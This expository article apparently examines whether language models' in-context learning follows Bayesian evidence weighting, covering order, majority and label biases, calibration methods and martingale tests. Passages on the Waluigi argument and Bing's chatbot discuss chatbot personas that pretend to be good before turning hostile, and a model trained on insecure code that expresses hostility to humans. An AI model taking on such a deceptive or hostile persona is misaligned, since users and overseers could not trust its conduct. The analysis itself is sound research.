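# Recency, majority and position biases in in-context learning as departures from Bayesian evidence weighting

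## What a Bayesian update that ignores order allows and forbids

In-context learning is a language model's adaptation to examples or earlier text in its context, with no change to its weights. The context is the text the model uses to predict the next word, which can include instructions, examples and earlier turns of a conversation. The weights are the numbers set during training. For example, to sort film reviews, someone can paste in a few reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", then add a new review and let the model supply the missing label. Each pair of review and label is a demonstration.

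Researchers often describe in-context learning as Bayesian updating. In this description, a model starts with a probability distribution over the kinds of text it might be continuing and updates it by Bayes' rule after each demonstration or turn. The kind of text may include a character. Two hundred honest and helpful replies from a chatbot are evidence for an honest and helpful character, but a few bad replies near the end might outweigh them. This is a concern because experiments have found that models give extra weight to recent examples, frequent labels and common words. But Bayes' rule requires less than one might expect, so a given case may not depart from it.

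### Hidden concepts and personas

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, were the first to read in-context learning this way, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). In their running example, GPT-3 (a large model of 2020) receives the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by an unfinished sentence about Marie Curie. It puts its highest probability on "Polish", though nothing in the prompt names the task. Xie and colleagues trace this to the way documents hang together. An encyclopedia biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a model will predict such pages badly unless it picks up from the first sentences which pattern the page follows. They call the pattern a latent concept. A prompt made of names and nationalities sets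 off the same inference, even though it is not a biography. In symbols,

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. The left side is the posterior predictive distribution. It is an average of what each concept predicts, and a concept counts for more in the average the more probable the prompt has made it.

As demonstrations accumulate, the weight should move to the concept they share. Xie and colleagues proved that it does under a condition they call distinguishability. After n demonstrations, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one scales as exp(n·r), where r is the average per demonstration of the log of the ratio between the text's probability under the rival and its probability under the true concept. If r converges to a negative value, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially. This requires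 each demonstration to provide enough information about the concept to outweigh a penalty for how unnatural prompts are as text. A prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example, which a biography would not do. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents drawn from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. Models trained on only one concept did not learn in context, and models trained on five failed on prompts from other concepts.

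Pretraining gives a more general reason to expect roughly Bayesian behaviour from large models. It minimises log loss, the penalty −log p for having given probability p to the word that came next. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, restates a theorem that the Bayesian posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss of any rule for predicting from a context. A model with unlimited capacity and data would therefore approach it, but how close a finite model comes has to be measured.

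A persona, meaning a character or pattern of conduct that a model may be continuing, is one such concept. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Behaviour is then evidence about character. Their main cases concern training. For example, a model trained to insert vulnerabilities into code can go on to express hostility to humans, because the sort of person who does the first is more likely to do the second. But they also describe an early method for turning a purely predictive model into an assistant, which was to put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Those conversations were a good record, meaning a run of earlier turns that fit a well-behaved persona, and they influenced the model entirely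 in context. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete an account of AI assistants their model gives, but the discussion below requires only that a context can support or undermine a persona.

### Exchangeability

Whether order should matter depends on where the observations come from. Observations are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y_σ(1), …, y_σ(n)) for every permutation σ.

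As *The Bayesian Way* (2025) puts it, the order of exchangeable observations conveys no information. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose a coin toss decides between an urn with 90% red balls and an urn with 10%, the rest blue, and someone then draws from the chosen urn, putting each ball back. The first ball is red with probability 50%. If it is red, the second is red with probability 82%, because the first draw is strong evidence about which urn was chosen. The draws are therefore not independent, but they are exchangeable, because red then blue has the same probability as blue then red, 9%.

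De Finetti's theorem (1931) gives the converse. If someone regards an endless sequence of yes-or-no observations as exchangeable, their probabilities must have the same form as in the urn case, as if chance had first picked a hidden rate from some distribution and then generated every observation independently at that rate. The distribution over rates acts as the Bayesian prior. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) concludes that a judgement that order is irrelevant is enough to justify the usual Bayesian model, without belief in a "true" model behind the data. The paper gives time series as the obvious case where that judgement fails. Yesterday's temperature is a better guide to today's than last month's is, so shuffling the days would lose information that a forecast needs.

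Conversations fall somewhere in between. A list of labelled film reviews is close to exchangeable, but each turn of a long conversation depends on earlier turns, and the character behind the replies might change. For now, suppose that a single, unchanging persona writes every reply.

### The log-odds sum

Let G be a well-behaved persona and B a badly behaved one, and let x₁ to xₙ be the replies so far. If each reply depends only on the persona (and on the request it answers), Bayes' rule takes a simple form once one passes to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

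log [P(G | x₁…xₙ) / P(B | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(G) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | G) / P(xᵢ | B)].

The left side of the equation is the current log odds of persona G over persona B, and the right side is the log odds before any reply plus one term per reply. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A reply that G is more likely to produce than B adds a positive term, and the only Bayesian reason to trust a long good record is that it adds many of these terms.

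Real models show something like this accumulation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a persona as the hidden task and its first-person statements as the evidence. Its experiments give a model lists of these statements and measure from its internal state how far it has moved towards the persona, on a scale where 1 is all the way. The final value, averaged over three personas, was 0.96.

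The sum rests on assumptions that can each fail. One is that the turns in the record can distinguish the personas. A thousand correct answers to arithmetic questions are almost no evidence of whether the character giving them would lie about money, because honest and dishonest characters answer arithmetic questions alike. Each answer adds a term close to zero, so the total stays close to zero even after a thousand answers.

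The right persona also needs a nonzero prior, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. This is why Xie and colleagues' models failed on concepts from outside their training. In chatbots, the prior seems to favor the Assistant heavily. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures surprisal, or how improbable a model rates a text, for text written in another character's voice when the prompt does not announce the character. Surprisal starts high and falls over the next several dozen tokens (word pieces) towards the level of a model whose prompt does announce the character. The paper interprets the fall as a likelihood-ratio update away from a prior concentrated on the Assistant. That is plausible, but surprisal would also fall if the model were only adapting to the vocabulary.

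Last, the update must treat every position equally. Each reply enters the sum once, at full weight, whether it came third or ninety-third.

### Two records

Under a Bayesian update that ignores order, a long good record can outweigh a few recent bad turns. Consider a reader of transcripts who knows nothing about a chatbot's rate of off-character turns (turns that a well-behaved persona would be unlikely to produce) and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The reader then sees 200 good turns and 5 off-character ones. Under this uniform prior, the probability that the next turn is off-character is the number of such turns so far plus one, divided by the total number of turns plus two, which gives 6/207, or about 2.9%. The answer is the same whether the five came first, last or scattered through the record. This prior therefore cannot justify a model's jumping to 30% when the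 five come in a row at the end but staying at 3% when they come at the start.

Under different hypotheses, exact Bayesian updating can let a few turns outweigh many. Suppose there are only two candidates, a good persona that slips on 0.1% of its turns and a bad persona that slips on 5%, and both start at even odds. A good turn favours the good persona by log(0.999/0.95), about 0.05 nats. A slip favours the bad persona by log(0.05/0.001), about 3.9 nats, so one slip cancels about 78 good turns. Two hundred good turns give 10.1 nats for the good persona and three slips give 11.7 nats against it, which leaves the bad persona with a probability of about 84%.

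The imbalance arises because the bad persona behaves well 95% of the time, so each good turn adds at most 0.051 nats of evidence for the good persona, even if that persona never slips. The evidence a slip gives for the bad persona has no upper limit, and it grows as slips become rarer under the good persona.

This also makes the result very sensitive to the good persona's slip rate, which is hard to know. The table gives the probability of the bad persona after 200 good turns and a varying number of slips, first for a good persona that slips on 0.1% of turns and then for one that slips on 1%. The bad persona slips on 5% of turns in both cases.

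| Slips | Bad persona, if the good one slips 0.1% of the time | Bad persona, if the good one slips 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 84% | 3% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 14% |

With three slips, the verdict is 84% if good characters slip once in a thousand turns and 3% if they slip once in a hundred. The prior matters less than one might hope, because odds of a thousand to one in favour of the good persona amount to 6.9 nats, less than the evidence from two slips.

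An 84% probability of the bad persona raises the chance that the next turn is off-character only to about 4.2%, because the bad persona in this example is mostly well behaved. That is still about forty times the good persona's rate. Another 34 good turns would bring the odds between the two personas back to even.

A Bayesian update that ignores order can therefore let a few turns outweigh many, and it can also produce a sudden collapse. If the three slips come at the end, the log-odds climb slowly to 10.1 nats in the good persona's favour, then drop within three turns to 1.7 nats against it. On a graph, this looks just like an overreaction to recent events. If the same three slips come at the start, the log-odds plunge at once, then rise slowly over 200 turns to the same 1.7 nats against the good persona. Only the endpoint distinguishes the two explanations, because reordering the same turns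 would change it under overreaction but not under a Bayesian update that ignores order.

### The Waluigi argument

In 2023 an informal argument popularized this asymmetry as the Waluigi effect, named after the scheming counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. According to the argument, a chatbot told to be good is a mixture of characters who really are good (luigis) and characters who are pretending (waluigis). Pretenders can be polite too, so a polite reply is only weak evidence against them, but a rude reply all but rules out the good characters, who are always polite. The author concluded that the bad characters are attractors, and that a long enough conversation will end with one of them. The evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in several published conversations and stayed hostile.

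The premise is sound and restates the second example above in words, but the conclusion does not follow, as several readers pointed out. Suppose the luigi always outputs A, the waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two start at even odds. Each A then doubles the odds for the luigi. Even if the conversation never ends, the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as the initial chance that the character was a waluigi. The argument includes the risk of exposure at every turn but omits the shift in the odds toward the luigi after each A. In Bayesian updating these two effects balance, so the expected belief after the next turn equals the current belief. This is called the martingale property.

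The second example shows the same thing. The evidence moves against the good persona by an average of 0.15 nats per turn when the bad persona is writing, and in its favour by about 0.05 when the good persona is writing. The evidence therefore does come to favour a good persona, but this takes roughly three times as long as exposing a bad persona that pretends to be good.

A better defence of the argument drops the assumption of perfect memory. If a model can take in only the last ten turns, its probability for the waluigi in the A-and-B example never falls below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B then stays at about 1 in 2,050 on every turn, so a B will come eventually. If an exposed waluigi then outputs nothing but B, the model never recovers. This defence works, but it relies on the model discarding evidence, which is a departure from full Bayesian updating. Present context windows also hold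 far more than ten turns, and slips drop out of the window just as good behaviour does, so a persona that slips only occasionally can regain its probability. The argument's author accepted that collapse is not inevitable.

Other objections challenged the likelihoods. Fiction also often features good characters who pretend to be bad, so a rude line does not rule out the luigi. Some users found that ChatGPT went back to refusing after one forbidden answer. Training a model on assistants that recover from small lapses would also make a lapse weaker evidence. These objections all amount to moving from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. They seem to me the strongest objections, because changing one slip rate by a factor of ten was enough to reverse the verdict.

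A different formal result has the same name. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, strengthening a benevolent persona in training must also raise the weight of an opposed one. That result concerns how training changes the mixture, not how turns in a context should add up.

### Reordering as the basic test

Checking a model's answer directly against Bayes' rule requires its prior and likelihoods, which nobody has for a pretrained model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* notes that there is no known prior over personas and no exact posterior to compare with. Almost any reaction to three slips is right for some choice of prior and likelihoods. But whatever they are, an update that ignores order gives the same result for every ordering of the same turns, so one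 can show the model those turns in two different orders and compare its answers. If the answers differ, the model is not doing exact order-blind updating, and one can conclude this without knowing the correct answer. A model that passed the test could still be badly wrong about how much a slip should count.

The reordering has to leave the evidence unchanged. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, distinguish task-preserving orderings, which keep all the relevant information, from semantic order, where position is part of the meaning. In a conversation, a request and its reply have to move together. Marks and colleagues point out that insecure code is a sign of malice when it is unprompted but indicates little when the user asked for it, so separating the code from the request would change the evidence. If the persona itself may change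 partway through, the turns are not exchangeable. A Bayesian who allows for such a changepoint should discount old turns, so favoring recent ones is not an error in that case. A clean test needs material where this justification does not apply, such as coin flips or independent demonstrations.

Models often respond to order even when it should not matter. Xie and colleagues trained a model on data built to make Bayesian inference the right strategy, then tested it on ten sets of four demonstrations, each in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. Even exact Bayesian inference might show some effect of order here, because each token in their artificial documents depends on earlier ones, which makes the evidence from separate demonstrations only approximately additive. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) offers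 methods for making in-context predictions more nearly exchangeable, which would be unnecessary if they were already exchangeable. Fan interprets position biases as deviations of the trained network from the ideal that do not undermine the assumption that the data are exchangeable.

Chlon and colleagues show how much such deviations worsen predictions. The expected log loss from using one arbitrary order equals the loss of the prediction averaged over all orders plus an extra term, which is never negative and is zero for a model that ignores order. This increase in loss, measured in bits, can be small. On sequences of 256 zeros and ones, two Qwen2.5 models (open-weight models from Alibaba) came within 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction of the exact Bayesian answer, after a slight smoothing of their probabilities. Chlon and colleagues conclude that a model can fail the reordering test and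 still predict almost as well as a Bayesian.

That is reassuring for coin flips but much less so for rare bad behaviour, because log loss increases very little when a model overestimates the probability of a rare event. A model that gave an off-character turn a probability of 4% when the correct figure was 0.1% would increase its log loss by only about 0.05 bits per turn, but would produce such turns forty times as often as it should.

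## GPT-3 sentiment prompts: majority, last and common labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) ran the reordering test on GPT-3 and gave three of its biases their current names: majority label bias, recency bias and common token bias. They used versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, along with the older GPT-2. They looked most closely at SST-2, a balanced set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. A typical prompt had four demonstrations, and the model's prediction was "Positive" or "Negative", depending on which it rated more probable as the next word.

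The 2.7-billion-parameter model was tested on ten sets of four demonstrations, with each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could take accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With just two demonstrations, a negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5% accuracy, and the reverse order gave 51.3%.

These extreme figures come from the smallest GPT-3 model. Given four demonstrations, it averaged 59.1% accuracy on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points across five sets of demonstrations, while the 175-billion-parameter version averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3. But size did not help on every task. The largest model averaged only 61.0% when sorting news articles into four topics, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points.

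### Three biases

A model can score near 50% on a balanced test set because it cannot tell good reviews from bad, or because it gives nearly every review the same label. GPT-3 scored near 50% mostly for the second reason. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) also tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, and found that most of the failing prompts produced very lopsided predictions.

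Majority label bias is a tendency to predict the most frequent label in the demonstrations. When one label outnumbered the other, the 2.7-billion-parameter model predicted it far too often. Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency in fact retrieval, where the model completes statements such as "Khalid Karami was born in" after seeing four completed ones. The model repeated one of the four earlier answers in 50.2% of cases, although one of them was correct in only 24.7%.

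Recency bias is extra weight for evidence because it comes late. After two positive reviews and then two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". This could even outweigh the majority: after three positive reviews and a final negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. (The paper's text prints this prompt as "P P N" but describes three quarters of its examples as positive, so a P is evidently missing.) In fact retrieval, the excess repetition was greatest for the last two answers:

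| Position of the earlier answer | Model repeated it | Repeating it was correct | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The model actually repeated the third answer most often. The fourth has the largest excess because it was correct less often.

Common token bias is a tendency to predict words that were frequent in pretraining. DBPedia, a dataset for classifying encyclopedia articles by subject, has fourteen equally frequent categories, but GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Even without demonstrations, the correlation between a category name's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

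### Which of them depart from Bayes' rule

Following the majority can be a sensible inference about base rates. If we apply the uniform prior from the earlier example of 200 good turns and 5 off-character ones to the share of positive reviews, then after three positive reviews and one negative, the next has a 4/6, or 67%, chance of being positive before we read it. Leaning towards "Positive" counts as a bias only because the test set was balanced, which nothing in the prompt indicated. If the test reviews had come in the same three-to-one ratio as the demonstrations, this leaning would have raised GPT-3's accuracy.

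*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) explains the bias in the same way. Pretraining text contains long runs of positive reviews, so some of the latent concepts a model learns produce only positive reviews. A few positive demonstrations therefore move the posterior towards such a concept.

The inference can still be too strong. On DBPedia, the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, and Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the label it had just seen. Under a uniform prior over the frequencies of fourteen categories, one example raises the probability that the next article is in the same category to only 2/15, about 13%. But someone who expected articles to arrive in batches on one subject could justify a much higher probability.

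Common token bias acts like a prior because it favours some answers before any evidence arrives. It is a poor prior for this task, since the frequency of the word "book" indicates little about how many articles concern books. Bayes' rule allows a poor prior, but it requires that demonstrations be able to change the result. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) found a label preference that demonstrations hardly changed. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3 and Qwen3.5. When the two classes were named "circle" and "square", the models chose "circle" for more than 80% of inputs in 170 of 172 conditions, with between 4 and 30 demonstrations. The demonstrations were evenly divided between the labels, so they gave no reason to prefer "square" overall, but a Bayesian would have learned from them that the label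 depended on the input.

The bias also depends less on word frequency than the name "common token" suggests, and "prior" describes it better. In 14 cases, a model collapsed, giving nearly every input the same label, and one label in the pair was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other. The more frequent label won in only 7 of them. The model's preference without demonstrations predicted the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases.

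Of the three biases, only recency breaks exchangeability, because the chance of a positive review should be 67% wherever the negative demonstration appears. The smallest GPT-3 moved against the base rate because one negative review came last. If a chatbot has a long record of good behaviour, majority bias would favour more of the same, but recency bias could let a few bad turns at the end outweigh that record.

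### Label words and prompt formats

A prompt's format also affects the labels. Zhao and colleagues wrote fifteen formats for the sentiment task, including questions and answers, imitation web pages and star ratings, with labels such as "good" and "bad" or "5" and "0". Some formats had higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy in every format varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another bias, which depends on how many tokens a label contains.

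Models can pick up the form of a label separately from its meaning. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, changed the labels "positive" and "negative" to "very positive" and "very negative". The probability of an answer beginning with "very" rose from under 0.1% without demonstrations to between 74% and 98% with them. With balanced demonstrations, the rise was this large whichever answer was correct.

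Liu also used nonsense labels, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", on a task whose sensible answers were "dog" and "cat". Four models gave these five words a combined probability of 42 to 67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu regards this as inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, because a mixture of nonsense words matches no coherent concept and should leave the model free to answer sensibly. That conclusion seems too quick, because someone who has seen eight answers in a row from a list of five odd words has good reason to expect a ninth from the same list. Liu's measurements inside one of the models are a stronger objection to the Bayesian account. They show the correct answer forming in the middle layers before later layers override it. But these measurements concern how the model computes its answer, and a Bayesian account of its predictions need not specify the steps.

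### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the three biases often simply shift the model's probabilities. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive at a 50% probability cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%, because the model could tell the reviews apart but gave them all too high a probability of being positive.

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled data. Contextual calibration estimates it without any, by asking the model to classify an input with no content. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive example, then put "N/A" where the next review should be. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. The method divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", then picks the label with the larger result.

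Suppose GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being positive. Dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the prediction changes to negative. Rescaled to add up to one, the probability of "Positive" is 48%. A review that starts at 68% gets 1.10 for "Positive" and 0.84 for "Negative", so it remains positive, at 57%. The cut-off has moved from 50% to 61.8%. (In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string.)

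In log-odds, the correction is a subtraction:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds − log(0.618/0.382) = original log-odds − 0.48 nats.

Every review loses the same 0.48 nats, so their ranking from most to least positive stays as it was.

Calibration cannot reweight the evidence. Suppose, as a simplification, that the log-odds for a review are the sum of a prior preference, a contribution from the review and a contribution from each demonstration, with the last demonstration counting three times as much as it should. When "N/A" replaces the review, the log-odds contain everything except the review's contribution, and calibration subtracts all of it. This removes the exaggerated effect of the last demonstration from the prediction, but also any legitimate evidence about base rates from the other demonstrations. The model still gives the last demonstration triple weight, so anyone who adds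 another demonstration has to measure the shift again.

Losing the base rate does no harm with balanced film reviews, but in a conversation the base rate may be what one wants to know. For the chatbot with 200 good turns followed by 5 off-character ones, a correction that sets the neutral answer to 50% would remove both the overreaction to the last five turns and the evidence from the 200 good ones.

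The method often improved results on classification tasks. With four demonstrations, it raised the smallest GPT-3's average accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On news topic classification, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 to 1.3 points. But the smallest model's standard deviation rose from 11.5 to 13.2 points on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type.

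Other evidence suggests that much of the problem is a shift. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* measured how often GPT-2 XL ranked a random positive review above a random negative one. The average was typically above 95% across prompts with different mixtures and orders of labels, even though the quality of its classifications varied widely. Lu and colleagues found that contextual calibration improved GPT-2 XL's accuracy considerably but still left large differences between orders. This means that either the order of the examples also affects how the model processes each review, or "N/A" measures the shift inaccurately.

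### Batch calibration and later corrections

"N/A" is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model tends to predict that the sentence answers the question, and the correction then introduces a new bias.

Batch calibration uses real inputs instead. It averages the model's score for each label over a batch of unlabelled test inputs, then subtracts that average from the score of every input:

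corrected score(label, input) = log p(label | input, prompt) − average of log p(label | input′, prompt) over the batch.

If the log-odds of "Positive" average +0.8 nats over a batch, subtracting that average moves a review at +0.5 to −0.3 and changes its label to negative. This correction is also a constant shift, and it depends on the batch being roughly balanced. If 80% of the reviews really are positive, the average should be above zero, and subtracting it removes correct information.

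Guo and Yuan compared contextual calibration with batch calibration on 45 cases of collapse, all with eight demonstrations and equal numbers of each label. Contextual calibration restored a balance between the labels in 16 cases and batch calibration in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36 of those 45. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the input once the shift was removed, so no cut-off could have helped. In one of Liu's tests, contextual calibration raised a small model's accuracy from 0% to only 60% when all eight demonstrations had the same label, which was wrong for the test item.

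Contextual calibration can reduce accuracy in later models. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, applied it to Qwen2.5 models with three demonstrations. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell on six of eight datasets, and the average fell from 74.1% to 72.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 77.4% to 78.2%. Their own method tracks how improbable each demonstration's label was under the model. Less expected labels shifted the model's later preferences more, as one would hope to see in a Bayesian learner.

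Average accuracy can also hide label bias. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured this bias in ten models on 279 tasks. One of their measures is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across labels, divided by its overall accuracy. With eight demonstrations, it was still around 0.4 for Llama-2 models. On a balanced task with two labels, that could mean 84% accuracy on one label and 36% on the other. Contextual calibration made the bias substantially worse in models trained to follow instructions. Reif and Schwartz's own method, which estimates the shift from the model's predictions on the demonstrations, worked better, but considerable bias remained.

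### Order sensitivity in newer models

The most direct measurement of order effects in newer models is in *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each task, the study put ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. It tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the order of a fixed set changed, and 2.3 when the set changed but the order stayed fixed.

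Li and colleagues conclude that order matters about as much as the choice of examples, which is true of these experiments. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to selection, at 2.3 points against 2.0. But both effects are small compared with the 39 points between the best and worst orders in the smallest GPT-3, because a standard deviation of 2 points typically puts only about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. Li and colleagues did not test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so their results don't show how much order matters in the strongest models.

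*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five orders of the same demonstrations. On tasks that did not require reasoning, accuracy varied little between orders when there were many demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, where each demonstration included a worked solution, accuracy varied more between orders as demonstrations were added. Worked solutions may build on one another, so this sensitivity to order doesn't necessarily mean that the model weighs evidence badly.

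Averages can hide large effects on individual prompts. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve demonstrations left the average preference between labels unchanged, but on half of the prompts the preference shifted by more than a nat (enough to take a probability from 50% to 73%). Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions, favour late demonstrations, while other heads counteract this effect.

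Strong recency still appears in some settings. Liu gave models eight demonstrations, seven with one label and one with the correct label for the test item. Accuracy was 100% when that single demonstration came last and 0% when it came first, the same as when it was absent. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and no instruction training, but the effect is as large as any in GPT-3.

Tan and colleagues found the opposite bias in Qwen2.5, which shifted away from the most recent label, though this effect faded as the number of demonstrations rose from 3 to 20. In an earlier study, from 2021, Lu and colleagues ranked the six possible arrangements of two positive and two negative labels by accuracy and found no consistent agreement between models, even between different sizes of GPT. If every model favoured the last label, the rankings should have been more alike.

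Some apparent anti-recency may be a response to a pattern in the labels. Guo and Yuan gave Llama-3 eight sentiment demonstrations whose labels alternated and ended with "negative", and it answered "positive" 91% of the time. With "true" and "false" as labels, it also favoured the label that would continue the alternation, choosing "true" after an even number of demonstrations, which ended with "false", and "false" after an odd number, which ended with "true". When they labelled the same reviews "ancient" and "modern", Llama-3 chose "ancient" 98% of the time after alternating labels but at most 17% of the time when identical labels were grouped together, although both prompts ended with "modern". Liu also found that strict alternation reduced accuracy in some models by 72 to 81 points compared with shuffled labels.

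Noticing a pattern of this kind can be good Bayesian reasoning. Suppose someone gives a 1% prior probability to the labels alternating and 99% to each label being a fair coin toss. Eight alternating labels are 128 times as probable under the first hypothesis, so its probability rises to 56%. A clearly worded review should still override the label expected from the pattern, and in these experiments it often did not. But the order of the demonstrations did contain information, so a test for recency needs shuffled demonstrations. A regular order can make a model more or less likely to repeat the last label, even if it weights early and late evidence equally.

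## Martingale tests of whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Reordering the demonstrations is one way to test for Bayesian updating without knowing a model's prior. Another is to let the model continue the sequence by itself and see whether its forecasts drift. If a Bayesian gives the next flip of a coin a 67% chance of heads, the flip after that should get 67% too, and so should the hundredth. The forecast will move as flips come in, but the possible moves should average out to zero. This is the martingale property, which the Waluigi argument overlooked. In symbols, for any observations so far and any k:

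p(next observation = z | z₁…zₙ) = p(k-th observation from now = z | z₁…zₙ).

The average is over the model's own predictions. If someone starts with a 50% forecast of heads and watches a real coin that lands heads 70% of the time, their forecast will climb towards 70% through ordinary learning.

### A two-flip example

Suppose every rate of heads is equally likely before any flips, and the first flip is heads. The rule used earlier for off-character turns gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Another head would raise the forecast to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which equals the current forecast.

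Exchangeability, meaning that order carries no information, guarantees that the next two flips have the same chance of heads. The first is heads in two cases, heads-heads and heads-tails, and the second is heads in heads-heads and tails-heads. The two chances are equal because heads-tails and tails-heads are equally probable (1/6 each in this example).

The reverse does not hold, because a predictor can depend on order without drifting. The table compares the Bayesian with four other rules, all of which start at 50%:

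| Rule | Heads forecast after one head | Average forecast one flip later | After heads, then tails | After tails, then heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Smoothing: average the old forecast with the latest flip | 75% | 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Fading data: halve the weight of old flips but keep the prior | 66.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
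| Exaggeration: square the Bayesian odds | 80% | 82% | 50% | 50% |

A drift test detects the exaggerating rule, which passes a reordering test because it uses only the counts. It also detects the fading rule, whose forecast drifts back towards 50% as the data lose weight. As with reordering, drift is an error only if the observations are exchangeable, since a Bayesian who thought the coin might be swapped for a new one would also expect the forecast to move towards 50%.

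### Recency without drift

The smoothing rule passes the martingale test even though it gives the latest flip as much weight as everything before it. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it has the martingale property and is also stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern is the same wherever one starts reading. Sequences generated by the smoothing rule are not stationary, so they are not exchangeable.

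Each flip moves the rule's forecast halfway to 0 or 1, so the forecast can settle only at one of those extremes. If the rule continues its own output, it ends in endless heads or endless tails. If a chatbot worked this way and currently had a 3% chance of an off-character turn, 3% of its conversations would eventually produce only off-character turns, although the average forecast across conversations would stay at 3% throughout. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that martingale predictions become exchangeable in the limit, but here they do so only because every turn is by then the same.

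The test also misses errors unrelated to order. For example, a model that ignores all evidence and always answers 50% passes every version. We can also infer little about runs of turns from a stable forecast for single turns. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) shows this for failures with an average probability of 10%. If the failure rate is certain to be 10%, the probability of no failures in the next four turns is 66%. That probability rises to 90% if there is instead a 90% chance that failures never happen and a 10% chance that they always do.

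### Coins, bell curves and an invented disease

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the martingale property into tests for language models. Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients. Halfway through, the company has a model generate the remaining 50 outcomes many times and uses the results to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the forecast shifts systematically as the model conditions on outcomes it has generated, the model is treating its own output as new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

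They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are history, though the method is still useful. There were three kinds of data:

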